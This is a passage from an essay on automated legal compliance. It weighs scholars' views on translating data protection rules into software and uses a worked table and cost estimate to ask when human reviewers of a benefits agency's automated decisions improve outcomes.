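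Pasquale considers this a useful way to study a rule, but it leaves many questions open. Does the provider have to make sure anyone reads the notice? Should a clinic whose patients mostly speak another language present it differently? What should an automated registration desk do if a patient refuses to sign? Programmers could write an answer to each question, but they would have to think of the question beforehand, and patients will keep doing things nobody expected.

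Duties can also conflict. A firm may have to keep records for a lawsuit while a customer has a right to have the same records deleted. In 2006, the researchers acknowledged that they could identify only trivial conflicts, and that automating the work without further validation would be premature. Today's language models could probably find many more conflicts, but the firm would still have to decide which risk to take.

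Tatiana Duarte's objection would apply even if the translation were perfect. She argues that organisations have to construct data protection norms, which would leave no finished norm for software to extract. According to LSTS's report of her talk, she said that an organisation must assess people's rights before and after each decision. She also saw a danger in leaving this work to companies, because they face different pressures than a legislature does and may not take fundamental rights seriously. Software could support or undermine compliance, depending on whether the organisation used it to protect those rights.

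The danger she describes is also an argument for some automation, because a shared version of the norm that the public can inspect may protect people better than versions each company writes for itself. At COHUBICOL's *Philosophers' Seminar 2023* (2023), whose organisers asked whether automated compliance was an oxymoron, the computer scientist Thomas Hildebrandt presented tools for this purpose, which let lawmakers, compliance managers and caseworkers build executable models together and trace each part back to the text of the law. Such models would answer much of Bamberger's complaint about private interpretation, but they would still need regular revision as people's circumstances changed.

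Orla Lynskey, a data protection scholar, wrote in her abstract for the seminar that automated compliance could give regulators clear audit trails and help organisations comply more closely with the law. She wrote that it could also hide harmful practices behind a "veneer of compliance" and make regulators' work harder.

### When reviewers make the result worse

Supporters of automation can reasonably reply that keeping people in the process helps only if they improve the result. The experiments described earlier show that they often don't. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) criticises the assumption that mandatory human oversight produces better outcomes whatever the cost or context. He estimates that a proposed California law on automated decisions could cost a firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. The estimate comes from four language models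 and covers more than human review, so it is weak evidence of what review costs.

The benefits agency can work out when its reviewers are worth keeping by comparing their results with those of software that reverses every flagged decision. The table does this for the agency's sensitive check, whose precision is 15 per cent, and for a hypothetical one that finds the same 900 violations with a precision of 95 per cent. The reviewers are again assumed to recognise 70 per cent of violations and to mistake 5 per cent of lawful decisions for violations.

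| Precision of the check | Who judges the flags | Violations corrected | Lawful decisions wrongly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Software | 900 | 4,950 |
| 15% | Reviewers | 630 | 248 |
| 95% | Software | 900 | 47 |
| 95% | Reviewers | 630 | 2 |

With the less precise check, the reviewers prevent about 4,700 wrong reversals but fail to correct 270 violations. With the more precise check, they prevent only 45 wrong reversals and still fail to correct 270 violations. The agency might then do better without them, unless a wrong reversal is much more harmful than an uncorrected violation. Real reviewers might adjust to the better check and confirm more of its flags, but their review would then change fewer outcomes.

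The cost of a mistake also matters. Reviewing the 5,850 flags from the less precise check takes 1,950 hours and would cost €78,000 at €40 an hour, or about €17 for each wrong reversal prevented. If the check concerns missing letters and the remedy is to post another copy, a mistake costs perhaps €1, so the agency should let the software send the letters. If the remedy restores several weeks of payments, a mistake costs far more than €17, so the review is worth the expense.

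Pasquale reaches a similar view without calculating the losses. He thinks replacing lawyers with software may be acceptable when little is at stake and people have no better help. He thinks a chatbot that issues fishing licences makes sense, but notes that even enthusiasts don't want robot judges to hand down prison sentences. He also warns that the savings on staff are immediately obvious, while the harm may appear later and fall on other people. In the table, the agency saves the reviewers' wages, but claimants bear the loss whenever the software misses a violation.

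### Facts and legitimacy

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can measure how often a tool and a reviewer are each right when they judge the same cases, how long a repair takes with and without human approval, and how much compliance costs before and after automation. If Ohm is right about paperwork, organisations' spending on it should fall sharply over the next few years. Whether grey areas exist is also partly a factual question. If lawyers who have the same evidence and enough time to discuss it still disagree about many cases, Marino and Lane's programme has a serious problem by their own account.

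To see what is in dispute besides accuracy and cost, suppose that an automated check always agreed with the courts and cost nothing to run. Few people would still want a reviewer to compare the dates for the rule on fourteen days' notice, but people would want someone to be able to explain the result and correct it if the letter log was wrong. Pasquale insists that particular people must be responsible for explaining automated judgements, but the owner of the check could do this without reviewing each claim beforehand.

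Even if an automated check for a term like "undue delay" agreed with every earlier court ruling, it would not fully answer the objection. A new kind of case might have no ruling to match, so someone would have to decide what the law should require. Bamberger and Duarte are concerned with who has the authority to make that decision and whose interests they consider. Making the check more accurate can't resolve this concern, because the correct result in such a case depends on what that person decides.

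The legal theorist Roger Brownsword raises another objection that greater accuracy would not resolve. He distinguishes complying with a rule from merely conforming because technology prevents anything else. For example, a driver whose car cannot exceed the speed limit conforms without choosing to comply. Brownsword thinks people lose something valuable when they can no longer choose to follow a rule.

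This concern is serious when technology controls citizens, but much less serious when it controls an agency's own decisions. The agency could program its software so that it cannot stop a payment until fourteen days after the notice. Its staff would lose the ability to break the rule, but nobody has a reason to protect that ability. They should still be able to make exceptions, because a claimant who asks the agency to stop her payments may not want to wait two weeks and then repay the money.

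The dispute over legitimacy becomes sharper if regulators automate too. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a company's AI asking a regulator's AI for guidance and receiving an answer almost instantly. To protect business secrets, the system might keep the company's disclosures from human officials unless a dispute arose later. O'Keefe and Frazier say many government tasks should remain exclusively human, and interpreting an unclear law for the first time seems a good candidate. Otherwise a company could rely for years on a regulator's interpretation that no human official had considered.
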